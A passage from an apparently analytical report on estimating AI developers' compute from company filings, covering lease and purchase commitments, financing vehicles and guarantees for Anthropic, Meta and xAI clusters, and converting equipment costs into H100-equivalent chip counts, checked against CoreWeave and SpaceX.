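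So a developer that had almost no chips in its accounts in June 2026 may have one of the larger recorded fleets within a few years. Some of that growth won't reflect added capacity. If Anthropic gives notice to SpaceX and moves the same work onto an equal number of leased chips, its recorded assets will rise by tens of billions of dollars but its compute won't change.

### Reading the commitments

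Compute commitments are contracts to pay for future capacity. Companies disclose them in a note but mostly don't record them as assets or debts. Between the end of 2025 and 30 June 2026, Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases signed but not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

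News reports of the total differ by hundreds of billions of dollars:

| Total ($bn) | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 475 | Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* | Cloud purchases from the main partners |
| 542 to 567 | Forlini | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
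| Up to 750 | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| 895.4 | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November, which filled in a total left blank a week earlier. The other figures draw on the October version. Global Data Center Hub warns against adding together the measures in that filing because they overlap.

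The $895.4 billion is a poor guide to the number of chips because it combines contracts of very different lengths. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre arrangements run for 20 years. A 20-year power contract at $1 billion a year adds $20 billion to the total, four times as much as a five-year chip contract at the same annual price.

A large part of the committed spending, about $213.8 billion, may also never be spent, because it is subject to termination rights or depends on conditions that the other party must meet before the contract starts, such as finding finance, facilities or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Another cloud company, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money.

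Payments by date are more informative than the total. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, of which only about $4.3 billion is conditional or terminable. These commitments are about 1.8 times its current annual rate of compute spending, which is $39.5 billion (third-quarter expense multiplied by four), before counting anything Anthropic buys beyond its minimums. Some of the money will pay for buildings, power and deposits, so capacity may not rise by as much, but a monitor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will have considerably more compute in late 2027 than in late 2026.

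Commitments give early notice of clusters that still have to be built, but an existing cluster can pass from one developer to another within weeks, so even a well-kept commitments note can miss the largest changes. Anthropic announced the SpaceX deal on 6 May, and SpaceX began to hand over capacity the same month. A regulator could not have learned from a note dated 31 December 2025 that over 220,000 GPUs were about to change hands.

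### Leases that have not started

A lease starts when the landlord makes the asset available, which for a data centre means a finished building with power and cooling. Until then, even if the contract is binding, the tenant records neither a right-of-use asset nor a lease debt and only discloses the future payments in a note. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) adds up these payments from the latest filings of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle and gets about $1,304 billion. In one quarter, Meta's figure grew by 27.5 per cent and Alphabet's by 53.2 per cent.

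The companies give wide ranges for when their leases will start. Oracle expects its leases to begin by its 2029 financial year, Microsoft by its 2034 year and Meta by 2036. A dollar of leases in Oracle's note is therefore better evidence of capacity in the next three years than a dollar in Meta's.

The notes add up future payments without discounting them. If a company agrees to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years from 2029, the note shows $15 billion, but the right-of-use asset in 2029 will be about $9.7 billion at 6 per cent interest. At the same interest rate, discounting would reduce five years of chip payments much less, from $5 billion to $4.2 billion.

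The five large companies' leases are mostly for buildings and related infrastructure. Microsoft describes its own as primarily for data centres, and Meta lists energy and network infrastructure alongside data centres. The tenant usually buys the chips separately, much later, so the totals indicate how much space and power the companies expect to have. Anthropic's not-yet-started leases are harder to interpret because it leases both buildings and chips. It states that its strategy is to secure data centre capacity early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A building it leases today may eventually hold Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD chips, and the choice will change how many H100e the same power supply can support.

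Megawatts would help more than dollars in estimating leased capacity, and a few suppliers publish them. In July TeraWulf, a data centre company, filed a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity between late 2027 and early 2028. Cape Fear Advisors found the filing by searching for Anthropic's name in other companies' reports, before Anthropic had published any of its own.

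### Count each chip once

Adding up property and right-of-use assets across the industry would count some rented chips twice and others once, depending on the contract. Under an operating lease, the owner keeps the chips in its property and the user records a right-of-use asset for them, so they are counted twice. Under a finance lease, the owner normally removes the chips from its property and records money due from the customer. Under a service contract, only the owner records them.

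The remedy is to leave dollars aside at this point and work in chips or H100e:

capacity a company can use = what it owns + what it rents from others − what it rents to others

Epoch AI follows this rule when it excludes the compute that Google rents to Anthropic from its figure for Google DeepMind. Suppose a cloud company owns 500,000 chips and rents 325,000 of them to a developer that owns 10,000.

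| | Owns | Rents from others | Rents to others | Can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 500,000 | 0 | 325,000 | 175,000 |
| Developer | 10,000 | 325,000 | 0 | 335,000 |
| Both | 510,000 | 325,000 | 325,000 | 510,000 |

The last column adds up to the number of chips that exist. Adding the cloud company's 500,000 to the developer's 335,000 would count the rented chips twice and give 835,000. The rule also works for longer chains. If a leasing company owns the chips, a cloud company leases them and a developer rents them from the cloud company, the cloud company's entries cancel out.

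An estimate can miss chips if it combines a supplier's June accounts with a customer's September ones, so the figures for both sides of a contract need to be from the same date. Future payments under the SpaceX contract are mostly for machines that Anthropic already uses, so adding commitments to the current fleet counts those machines twice.

The subtraction is the hard part in practice, because suppliers seldom disclose which chips they have rented to whom. No SpaceX filing since its prospectus has named Anthropic. CoreWeave announced a multi-year Anthropic deal in a press release in April, but a July search by Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 SEC filings. Google and Amazon include their contracts with Anthropic, probably its two largest at the time, in much larger totals. The developer's accounts usually show that it rents a lot of compute, but an estimator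 often has to rely on announcements and press reports to decide which supplier's fleet to subtract it from.

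## Trace compute owned by joint ventures and financing vehicles

Rented chips are fairly easy to trace when a listed cloud company owns them. Some AI hardware instead belongs to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that investors set up to own and finance particular assets. The vehicle borrows against future rent to buy the chips or the building, and usually does nothing else. Its assets appear in the accounts of the company using the hardware only if that company has to consolidate the vehicle, which means reporting the vehicle's assets and debts as if the two were one company.

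### Who has to consolidate a vehicle

IFRS 10, the international standard on consolidation, requires a company to consolidate any entity it controls. A company controls an entity if it has power over the activities that most affect the entity's returns, is exposed to returns that vary with the entity's performance, and can use its power to change those returns.

US GAAP has a separate consolidation test for variable interest entities (VIEs). A VIE typically has too little equity to finance itself without further support, or shareholders who lack the usual decision-making rights, so voting rights are a poor guide to control. A company consolidates a VIE if it directs the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the VIE.

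Under either set of accounting rules, a company can promise to cover most of a financing vehicle's losses and still leave the vehicle out of its accounts, provided someone else makes the vehicle's important decisions.

Suppose a vehicle borrows $9 billion, raises $1 billion of equity and buys 250,000 chips at $40,000 each. An AI developer owns 20 per cent of the equity and rents all the chips for four years at $2 billion a year. The total rent of $8 billion is less than the debt, so what the investors gain or lose depends on who rents or buys the chips afterwards and at what price. The developer consolidates the vehicle if it makes those decisions, because it then has both power over the vehicle and exposure to its results, but not if the outside investors make them. The table assumes US rules, an operating lease and a 6 per cent discount rate.

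| Developer's accounts on the first day of the lease ($bn) | Developer decides | Outside investors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 10.0 | 0 |
| Right-of-use asset | 0 | 6.9 |
| Stake in the vehicle | 0 | 0.2 |
| Borrowing | 9.0 | 0 |
| Lease debt | 0 | 6.9 |
| Outside investors' share of the equity | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chips the developer uses | 250,000 | 250,000 |

In the second case, the outside investors may not record the chips as property either. Investment funds generally report their holdings at fair value instead of consolidating them, so a fund would report a stake of about $0.8 billion. The 250,000 chips would then appear as property only in the vehicle's own accounts, which are usually private.

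### Guarantees and sale-and-leasebacks

Lenders to such a vehicle worry that the user will leave and the equipment will sell for little. Under a residual value guarantee, a guarantor agrees to pay the shortfall, up to a cap, if the asset is worth less than a stated amount on a given date. For example, if the vehicle above will still owe $3 billion after four years, the chips' manufacturer might guarantee that the chips will be worth that much then. If they sold for $2 billion, the manufacturer would pay $1 billion.

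A tenant that guarantees the value of what it rents records only the part it is likely to have to pay, which is often nothing. Other guarantors normally record the fair value of the guarantee, usually a small part of the maximum payment, and disclose the maximum in a note. Neither kind of guarantee changes the guarantor's property figure, because it is a promise to pay money and gives no control over the machines.

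A sale-and-leaseback reduces a company's reported property without reducing the compute it uses. If a company sells chips at their book value of $4 billion and rents them back for three years at $1.2 billion a year, its property falls by $4 billion and a right-of-use asset of about $3.2 billion appears elsewhere on its balance sheet. Under US rules, however, if the leaseback is long enough to be a finance lease, the deal doesn't count as a sale, so the company keeps the chips in its property and records the $4 billion as a loan.

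Companies can also transfer data centres to outside parties before construction is finished. In March 2026 Meta approved a plan to contribute data centre assets with a book value of $1.48 billion to a third party that would develop them jointly with Meta, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Meta reclassified the assets, mostly land and construction in progress, from property to other current assets.

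### Google's chips, Broadcom's guarantee and Anthropic's lease

In June 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced $35 billion of financing, arranged with Blackstone and several banks, for more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. The financing vehicle draws the money over several years, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026), so the $35 billion is weak evidence of how many chips Anthropic had that summer.

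According to Quartz (2026), Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit set up a vehicle that raised debt and equity, bought Google TPUs supplied by Broadcom and leased them to Anthropic. The vehicle issued three classes of notes. Broadcom guarantees the two senior classes, one of which pays 5.75 per cent, and Cape Fear Advisors put the guaranteed amount at $29 billion. The third class, $4.5 billion of B notes, has no guarantee and pays 8.5 per cent.

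If Anthropic stopped paying while all the notes were outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, the senior noteholders would receive that money, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $14 billion they were owed. The B noteholders would lose their $4.5 billion, and the vehicle's shareholders would lose their entire investment.

The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* describes a narrower promise, in which Broadcom covers missed interest payments. Quartz's account, in which Broadcom repays the full balance, fits the $29 billion better, because five years of interest on that amount at 5.75 per cent would come to only about $8 billion.

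| Party | Role | What its accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User | A lease in the notes until it starts, then probably the chips themselves |
| The vehicle | Legal owner | Rent due from the lease, in private accounts |
| Broadcom | Supplier and guarantor | Revenue from the sale, and a guarantee of $29 billion for "a customer" |
| Apollo's funds and other lenders | Lenders | Notes, as investments |

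The first row assumes that the vehicle's leases resemble the five-year equipment leases in Anthropic's prospectus, which would normally count as finance leases. If so, the chips appear on the user's balance sheet even though another company legally owns them. Broadcom is the lessor in those five-year leases, so it may rent the chips from the vehicle and sublease them to the user, which wouldn't change the count.

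### Meta's campus in Louisiana

The buildings at Meta's Hyperion campus are outside Meta's accounts, but the chips are probably inside them. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the joint venture developing the campus, and Meta owns 20 per cent. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reports that the cost of about $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, and doesn't mention chips.

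The size of the budget also suggests that the venture won't own the computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Hyperion at about 2 gigawatts. Scaling his costs for a 200-megawatt campus to that size gives $26 billion for buildings and power, and another $56 billion for computing equipment. Meta will presumably buy most of that equipment and record it in its own servers line.

Meta has agreed to rent the campus for four years starting in 2029, with options to extend to 20 years in total. Meta also guarantees the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it pays any shortfall below a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. Meta's maximum exposure was $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026, according to the 10-Q.

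| Part of the exposure | $bn | On Meta's balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the venture | 2.37 | Yes, as an investment |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.31 | Not until the leases start in 2029 |
| Guarantee of the campus's value | About 28 | No, because Meta thinks payment is not probable |
| Further contributions to building costs | About 3.3 | Not until Meta pays them |

The last figure is the total less the other three. Only about 5 per cent of the exposure is on the balance sheet.

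Meta doesn't consolidate the venture because it concluded that it lacks the power the US test requires. In its view, the decisions that most affect the venture's performance are about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants or selling buildings, and it can't direct them. That reading is debatable, because Meta is the only tenant, manages the construction and the property, and would bear much of any fall in value. But it can leave after four years, and someone else would then decide what to do with a very large and specialised site.

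IFRS 10 treats a large exposure to losses as a sign, but not proof, that a company has power over an entity, so a company reporting under IFRS would face much the same argument. Meta's auditor, EY, marked the decision not to consolidate as a key audit matter, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated! Ernst & Young issues warning* (2026). Auditors use that label for the judgements they found hardest to test, and it doesn't mean they found the company's answer wrong.

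Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements hide obligations. The venture borrowed about 90 per cent of the project's value at 6.58 per cent interest. He thinks Meta would have paid at least one percentage point less on its own bonds. He estimates the extra interest at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta ultimately pays it through its rent. In his view, Meta accepts this so that investors keep valuing it more like a software company than an owner of heavy infrastructure.

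He also writes that Meta is certain to owe either the later rent or the guarantee payment, though it records neither. That is too strong, since Meta could leave and pay nothing if the campus were worth more than the threshold. But his wider point holds, because a slump in demand for data centres would make Meta want to leave and would also mean it owed a large payment if it did.

Meta has already announced a venture with BlackRock that follows this arrangement, for a campus in El Paso. It has the same 80/20 split, four-year leases and a guarantee threshold of about $13 billion.

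Van Nieuwerburgh observes that hyperscalers mostly pay for IT equipment themselves and use outside debt for buildings and power. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) likewise finds that corporate bonds have been their main source of outside finance, with more than $100 billion issued in 2025. This makes chips easier to count, because those a company buys with its own bonds stay in its reported property. But Van Nieuwerburgh adds that technology companies have begun to finance chips through separate vehicles too.

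### xAI's Colossus 2

Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) discusses the two companies together, but xAI's vehicle, unlike Meta's, was for the chips. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the vehicle would raise about $20 billion, up to $12.5 billion of it in debt, to buy Nvidia processors for the Colossus 2 cluster in Memphis and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in the equity. In January 2026 Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for a fund of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia chips, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary.

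If the rent stops and the chips sell badly, the vehicle's shareholders, including Nvidia, bear the first losses, followed by the lenders, who have a claim on the chips. Nvidia books revenue from the sale and also owns part of the buyer. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises a Federal Reserve report that calls this pattern "circular financing". It adds that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of GPUs that smaller companies pledge as collateral.

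SpaceX, which owns xAI, now holds the lease, and a five-year lease would normally put the chips on its balance sheet. SpaceX also rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so the same chip could legally belong to the vehicle, appear in SpaceX's accounts and count towards Anthropic's capacity.

### The Federal Reserve's three trillion dollars

The Federal Reserve first looked closely at these obligations in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of leases not yet started. They also had more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which commit a buyer to pay whether or not it takes the goods.

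The Fed warned that these sums are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. The total includes each guarantee at its maximum amount, although the guarantor may never pay. The same building can also be subject to both rent and a guarantee, as at Hyperion.

The Fed published only the totals. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt them from the seven companies' filings for dates near 30 June.

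| Type of obligation | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | 1,140 |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their maximum | 115 |

Most of the $3.2 trillion doesn't measure compute. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts includes energy and content. Nvidia's $279 billion is for supplies and manufacturing capacity to make chips, and some of its customers' purchase contracts probably cover the same chips.

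Guarantees make up about 4 per cent of the total, but they are more useful for finding hidden clusters because each can usually be traced to particular sites or equipment. Alphabet has $51.4 billion of guarantees, including $43.8 billion of what it calls credit backstops for data centre VIEs. Broadcom has $29 billion and Meta $28 billion. In August, after the dates in the table, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing.

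### Following a cluster through four sets of filings

The work usually starts from a name or a press report, and then goes through the filings of each party in turn.

1. *The user.* Read the notes on leases, including those not yet started, and on purchase commitments. Search for "variable interest" and "maximum exposure to loss", since US companies must describe significant vehicles that they use but don't consolidate. Compare changes in property with those in assets held for sale, which can reveal a transfer to a venture.
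2. *The owner.* Look for the vehicle's own accounts, then for any listed parent. In the United States, lenders usually register their claims on equipment in a state's public records, and in Britain companies register such charges at Companies House. These records can confirm that a vehicle exists and has pledged chips, but seldom give a useful count.
3. *The guarantor.* Check the note on guarantees and any report of a major new contract. Match the amount, the date and the length of the promise with the user's lease.
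4. *The chip supplier.* Look for large unnamed customers, stakes in vehicles that buy its chips, and press releases about the same deal.

When a filing doesn't name the developer, a press release often does. Broadcom's filing on the TPU guarantee refers only to "a customer", whereas the release about the financing names Anthropic. Searching filings for the developer's name alone can therefore miss the most important documents. It is also laborious. Cape Fear Advisors found 999 filings that mentioned Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, but most were from funds that held its shares.

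Dollar figures for the same chips can differ by billions if the user's figure is rent over five years and the guarantor's is a loan balance. Chip counts, megawatts and delivery dates are better for matching, where any of the parties gives them.

### Where the trail ends

Much of the debt soon leaves the companies that publish detailed accounts. Quartz reported that other investors took about half of the Anthropic vehicle's notes. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against big companies' leases. Private credit also makes the total amount hard to measure. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that in a sell-off "it is hard to know where risk resides".

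US insurers list their bonds one by one in reports to state regulators, so some of a financing vehicle's notes appear there under its name. Private credit funds publish no comparable list, and their main report to the SEC is confidential and contains mostly aggregate figures. This gap matters a great deal for tracing losses but less for tracing compute, because a list of noteholders wouldn't show how many chips the vehicle had bought or who was using them.

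Compute is harder to trace when its user doesn't publish accounts. The tenant at the Ohio campus is OpenAI, which is private, and Nvidia's guarantee is one of the few traces in a large listed company's filings. The guarantee takes effect as the leases start and pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments, so it is evidence of rent that OpenAI has agreed to pay, but it doesn't give a number of chips. Without a listed guarantor, a private developer could rent a cluster from a privately financed vehicle, and the only public record would be the supplier's revenue, which also includes sales to other customers.

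## Convert the corrected figure into chips and test it

After correcting a company's equipment figure and tracing what its vehicles own, an estimator still has an amount in dollars. Converting that amount into capacity takes only a few steps, and a few companies publish enough about their physical fleets to test the result.

### The conversion

For each year, take what the company added to its equipment and keep the share it spent on AI servers and their networking. Divide by that year's price per chip, including the chip's portion of the server and network, and multiply by the chip's speed in H100e. Then add up the years and subtract what the company has retired:

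capacity = sum over all years of (additions × chip share ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip) − retired capacity

If a company publishes only net book value, an outsider can still work out the additions:

additions = closing net book value − opening net book value + depreciation for the year

The estimator also has to add back write-downs and the book value of anything sold. The price has to cover the same items as the chip share, because dividing spending on servers and networks by the price of a bare chip overstates the number of chips.

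| Step | Input for a company that buys from Nvidia | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | Balance sheet and depreciation | Small for the total, large for running chips, because new ones wait in construction in progress |
| Chip share | 84% of computing equipment, as on Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus | Perhaps 10 points either way at an AI cloud company, much wider where ordinary servers are in the same line |
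| Price per chip | $40,000 for an H100, $50,000 for a Blackwell | $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100; published rack prices imply $39,000 to $90,000 for a Blackwell |
| H100e per chip | 1 for an H100, 2.53 for a Blackwell | Up to 18% if the mix is unknown |
| Retirements | Recorded cost of scrapped equipment | About 3% of cost a year at Microsoft and Meta, and less of capacity |

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is a nearly ideal test case because it does little except rent out Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the company disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity for the end of 2024. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 850 megawatts of active power a year later, across 43 data centres. The company published no GPU count for 2025, so the test for that year has to use an estimate.

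edgar.tools gives the company's net property and equipment at both dates. The yearly charges in PortfolioSavvy's *Depreciation of CoreWeave, Inc. from 31 Dec 2023 to 31 Dec 2025* make it possible to rebuild the recorded cost, if CoreWeave retired little and charged little before 2023.

| $ billion | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net property and equipment | 11.9 | 30.6 |
| Depreciation charged since the start of 2023 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
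| Recorded cost | 12.9 | 33.9 |

CoreWeave therefore added about $21.0 billion in 2025. Two other published figures for that year are much lower. PortfolioSavvy's *Payments to Acquire Property, Plant, and Equipment of CoreWeave, Inc* gives cash payments of $10.3 billion, which leave out equipment that the company has received but not yet paid for. Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives capital expenditure of $14.9 billion. That figure probably counts equipment only when it goes into service, since 55 per cent of it fell in the fourth quarter, when 53 per cent of the year's new megawatts came online.

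Depreciation gives a separate estimate of the equipment in service, because companies don't depreciate construction in progress:

average cost in service during a quarter = the quarter's depreciation × 4 × useful life in years

CoreWeave charged $783 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2025. On its six-year asset life, that implies an average of $18.8 billion of equipment in service, at original cost. Adding half of the quarter's $8.2 billion of capital expenditure gives about $22.9 billion at year-end. The same depreciation calculation gives an average of $8.7 billion for the last quarter of 2024, which is a little low for year-end because CoreWeave was still adding machines.

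The conversion can start from either total. The table uses the inputs above and assumes no retirements and an average of 2.15 H100e per chip bought in 2025. That average comes from Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's purchases, about three-quarters of which were Blackwells.

| | Chips, end of 2024 | Chips, end of 2025 | H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all recorded cost | 270,000 | 624,000 | 1,030,000 |
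| From cost in service | 184,000 | 421,000 | 695,000 |
| Running, by CoreWeave's count (2024) or outside estimate (2025) | 250,000 | 497,000 | 781,000 |
| Outside estimate including chips awaiting power | | 520,000 | 852,000 |

Recorded cost overstates the number of chips for 2024 by 8 per cent and capacity for 2025 by 21 per cent. Cost in service understates them by 27 and 11 per cent respectively. Recorded cost came close for 2024 partly by luck. It included equipment that wasn't running yet, which raised the count, but the assumed price of $40,000 per H100 was probably more than CoreWeave paid, which lowered it.

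By the end of 2025, about $11 billion of recorded cost was not yet in service. If 84 per cent of that was for AI servers and networking, it would pay for about 185,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI's estimate of chips awaiting power is far lower, at about 71,000 H100e, or 28,000 Blackwells. If that estimate is right, the rest of the $11 billion was for buildings, electrical equipment and deposits. This is plausible because CoreWeave says it is increasingly building its own sites.

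Skipping these steps and dividing the net book value by $40,000 gives 764,000, close to the 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave probably had running. But the result is a count of chips, and CoreWeave had only about 500,000. It comes close to the H100e figure because two errors cancel. The division overcounts the chips, but it also treats each one as a single H100e, when a Blackwell does two and a half times the work of an H100 and costs only a little more. Growth is a fairer test. In 2025 net book value rose 2.6-fold, while power rose 2.4-fold and capacity in H100e rose about 3.1-fold.

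### Chips per megawatt

Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's fleet from power, without using its property accounts. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the GPUs were H100s or the similar H200s. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, and the rest goes to other parts of the server, the network and storage. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the 1,275 watts that a server draws per chip by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment and got 1,454 watts.

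For 2025 it had only power figures, which rose by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts over the four quarters. It assumed that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's chips in the same mix as other customers outside China, a few weeks or months before switching them on. Dividing each chip type's share of the new power by its watts per chip gives a total of about 247,000 GPUs.

| Chip | Watts of IT power per chip | Chips per megawatt | H100e per megawatt |
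|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,472 | 679 | 679 |
| Nvidia Blackwell in GB200 racks | 2,080 | 481 | 1,220 |
| Nvidia Blackwell in GB300 racks | 2,258 | 443 | 1,120 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 1,148 | 754 |
| Google TPUv7 | About 1,700 | About 590 | About 1,350 |

A megawatt can therefore support twice as much capacity in one company's data centre as in another's. But large fleets mix old and new chips, so their averages differ less. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply about 890 H100e per megawatt for OpenAI and 865 for Anthropic, and the figure for CoreWeave is about 920. An outsider who knows only that a fleet is large and was built up over several years could assume 900 and probably be within 10 or 15 per cent.

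The ratio is less reliable for a single site. Epoch AI checked its CoreWeave estimate using the ratio at the Abilene campus, 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026, and got 734,000 H100e for CoreWeave. But Abilene uses Blackwell chips, and a full campus of those should have well over 1,000 H100e per megawatt. Some of its halls may have had power but no chips yet.

### SpaceX

SpaceX's accounts are easier to use in one respect, because they list servers and networking equipment separately, at cost. The total was $6.9 billion at the end of 2024 and $22.7 billion a year later. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company restated all earlier periods to include xAI and the social network X, so a little of the $6.9 billion is probably for X's older servers.

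The conversion gives 145,000 chips for 2024 and another 265,000 for 2025, or 410,000 in all. At 2.15 H100e for each of the newer chips, that is about 716,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e as certainly running at the end of 2025, from 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 110,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2. Including another 110,000 Blackwells that came online at Colossus 2 by April 2026 would bring the fleet to 450,000 chips, or 832,000 H100e.

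The accounts suggest that SpaceX already had many of those extra chips in December. If it had only 340,000 chips, each would have cost about $67,000, including its share of the server and network. With 450,000 chips, each would have cost about $50,000, which is much closer to known prices. SpaceX also owed suppliers $7.1 billion for property at year-end, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which fits a large delivery late in the year.

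The power figures support the same conclusion, but less clearly. SpaceX's prospectus reports a "nameplate compute draw" of 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 a year later and 1.0 in March 2026, although Epoch AI wrote that SpaceX gave no capacity figure for the end of 2025. At the watts per chip in the table above, 340,000 chips would draw about 590 megawatts and 450,000 about 830. If the company's figure is IT power, nearly all of the extra chips were running in December 2025.

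Fewer chips could have been running in December if the reported power includes cooling and other overhead. If all 450,000 chips were running by the end of March, when SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt, the overhead would be about 20 per cent, and the 0.8 gigawatts in December would imply about 670 megawatts of IT power. That is enough for about a third of the extra chips, which would bring the total to roughly 650,000 H100e.

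Epoch AI's satellite-based model, however, still put Colossus 2 at its original 110,000 chips in January 2026. It gave a one-in-three chance that any of the other chips were running by the end of December. The three sources can be consistent, because a company can own machines and owe money for them before it finishes the cooling.

Some published figures fail this kind of check. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that an early draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, and infers that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in under a month. Blackwells at $50,000 each cost about $24 million per megawatt, so the draft figure must exclude the computing equipment. At that chip price, Anthropic's original monthly fee of $1.25 billion would take about nine months to cover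 the 220,000 chips alone.

### From depreciation back to cost

According to Epoch AI, SpaceX also reported that its GPU depreciation rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. Multiplying a yearly charge by the useful life gives the cost of the equipment. With the six-year life Epoch AI assumes for SpaceX, the increase corresponds to $10.0 billion of chips, or 200,000 at $50,000 each.

That calculation works only if the chips ran for the whole of 2025 and none of 2024. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI, except the mid-2025 date for the 30,000 Blackwells, which is a guess.

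| Chips | Cost at the prices above ($bn) | Running from | Rise in yearly depreciation, 2024 to 2025 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 H100s | 4.0 | September 2024 | 0.44 |
| Colossus 1, 100,000 H100s and H200s | 4.0 | February 2025 | 0.61 |
| Colossus 1, 30,000 Blackwells | 1.5 | Mid-2025 | 0.13 |
| Colossus 2, 110,000 Blackwells | 5.5 | October 2025 | 0.23 |
| Total | 15.0 | | 1.41 |

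The shortcut's $10.0 billion is close to the $11.0 billion that equipment started in 2025 cost in this reconstruction, because two errors partly offset each other. The shortcut counts the 2024 cluster's first full year of depreciation as $2.7 billion of new chips, and it counts only a quarter of what SpaceX spent on Colossus 2. A cluster that starts on 31 December adds nothing to that year's depreciation, so the shortcut would miss it entirely.

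The total is also 16 per cent below the $1.673 billion that SpaceX reported. A five-year life would raise it to $1.69 billion. Starting another 110,000 Blackwells in November would raise it to $1.56 billion, and higher chip prices would raise it too. One published number isn't enough to tell which of these explains the gap.

Quarterly charges reduce the timing problem. SpaceX reported $1,493 million of depreciation and amortisation in its AI business for the first quarter of 2026, against $771 million a year earlier. Multiplying the $722 million difference by four to annualise it, and by six for a six-year life, gives $17.3 billion of equipment put into service between the two quarters. That figure includes buildings and power equipment, which last longer than six years, so multiplying by six understates their cost.

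Neither yearly nor quarterly charges include anything for fully depreciated chips that are still running.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

For the largest buyers, Epoch AI starts from the seller's accounts. It estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from its revenue and average prices, and then divides them among customers. The basic sum for each large American buyer is

company's Nvidia H100e = Nvidia's H100e sold outside China × company's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue × adjustment for bulk discounts

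Nvidia doesn't publish named customers' shares of its revenue, but in most quarters it reports the share of its data centre revenue that comes from large cloud providers, usually about half. For individual companies, Epoch AI uses outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each bought in 2024, including 485,000 by Microsoft and 224,000 by Meta. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of estimates and divided by 88 per cent, the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from data centres.

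| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue, to 2024 | Share of its data centre revenue, to 2024 | Share of data centre revenue used for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.5% | 11% | About 13% |
| Amazon | 7% | 8% | About 9% |
| Google | 7% | 8% | About 9% |
| Oracle | | About 5% | 7–8% |

The analysts' estimates end in early 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted them to agree with Nvidia's later statements and with the buyers' capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024, which is hard to believe because Meta was spending much more on AI. A share of 13 or 14 per cent removes the problem.

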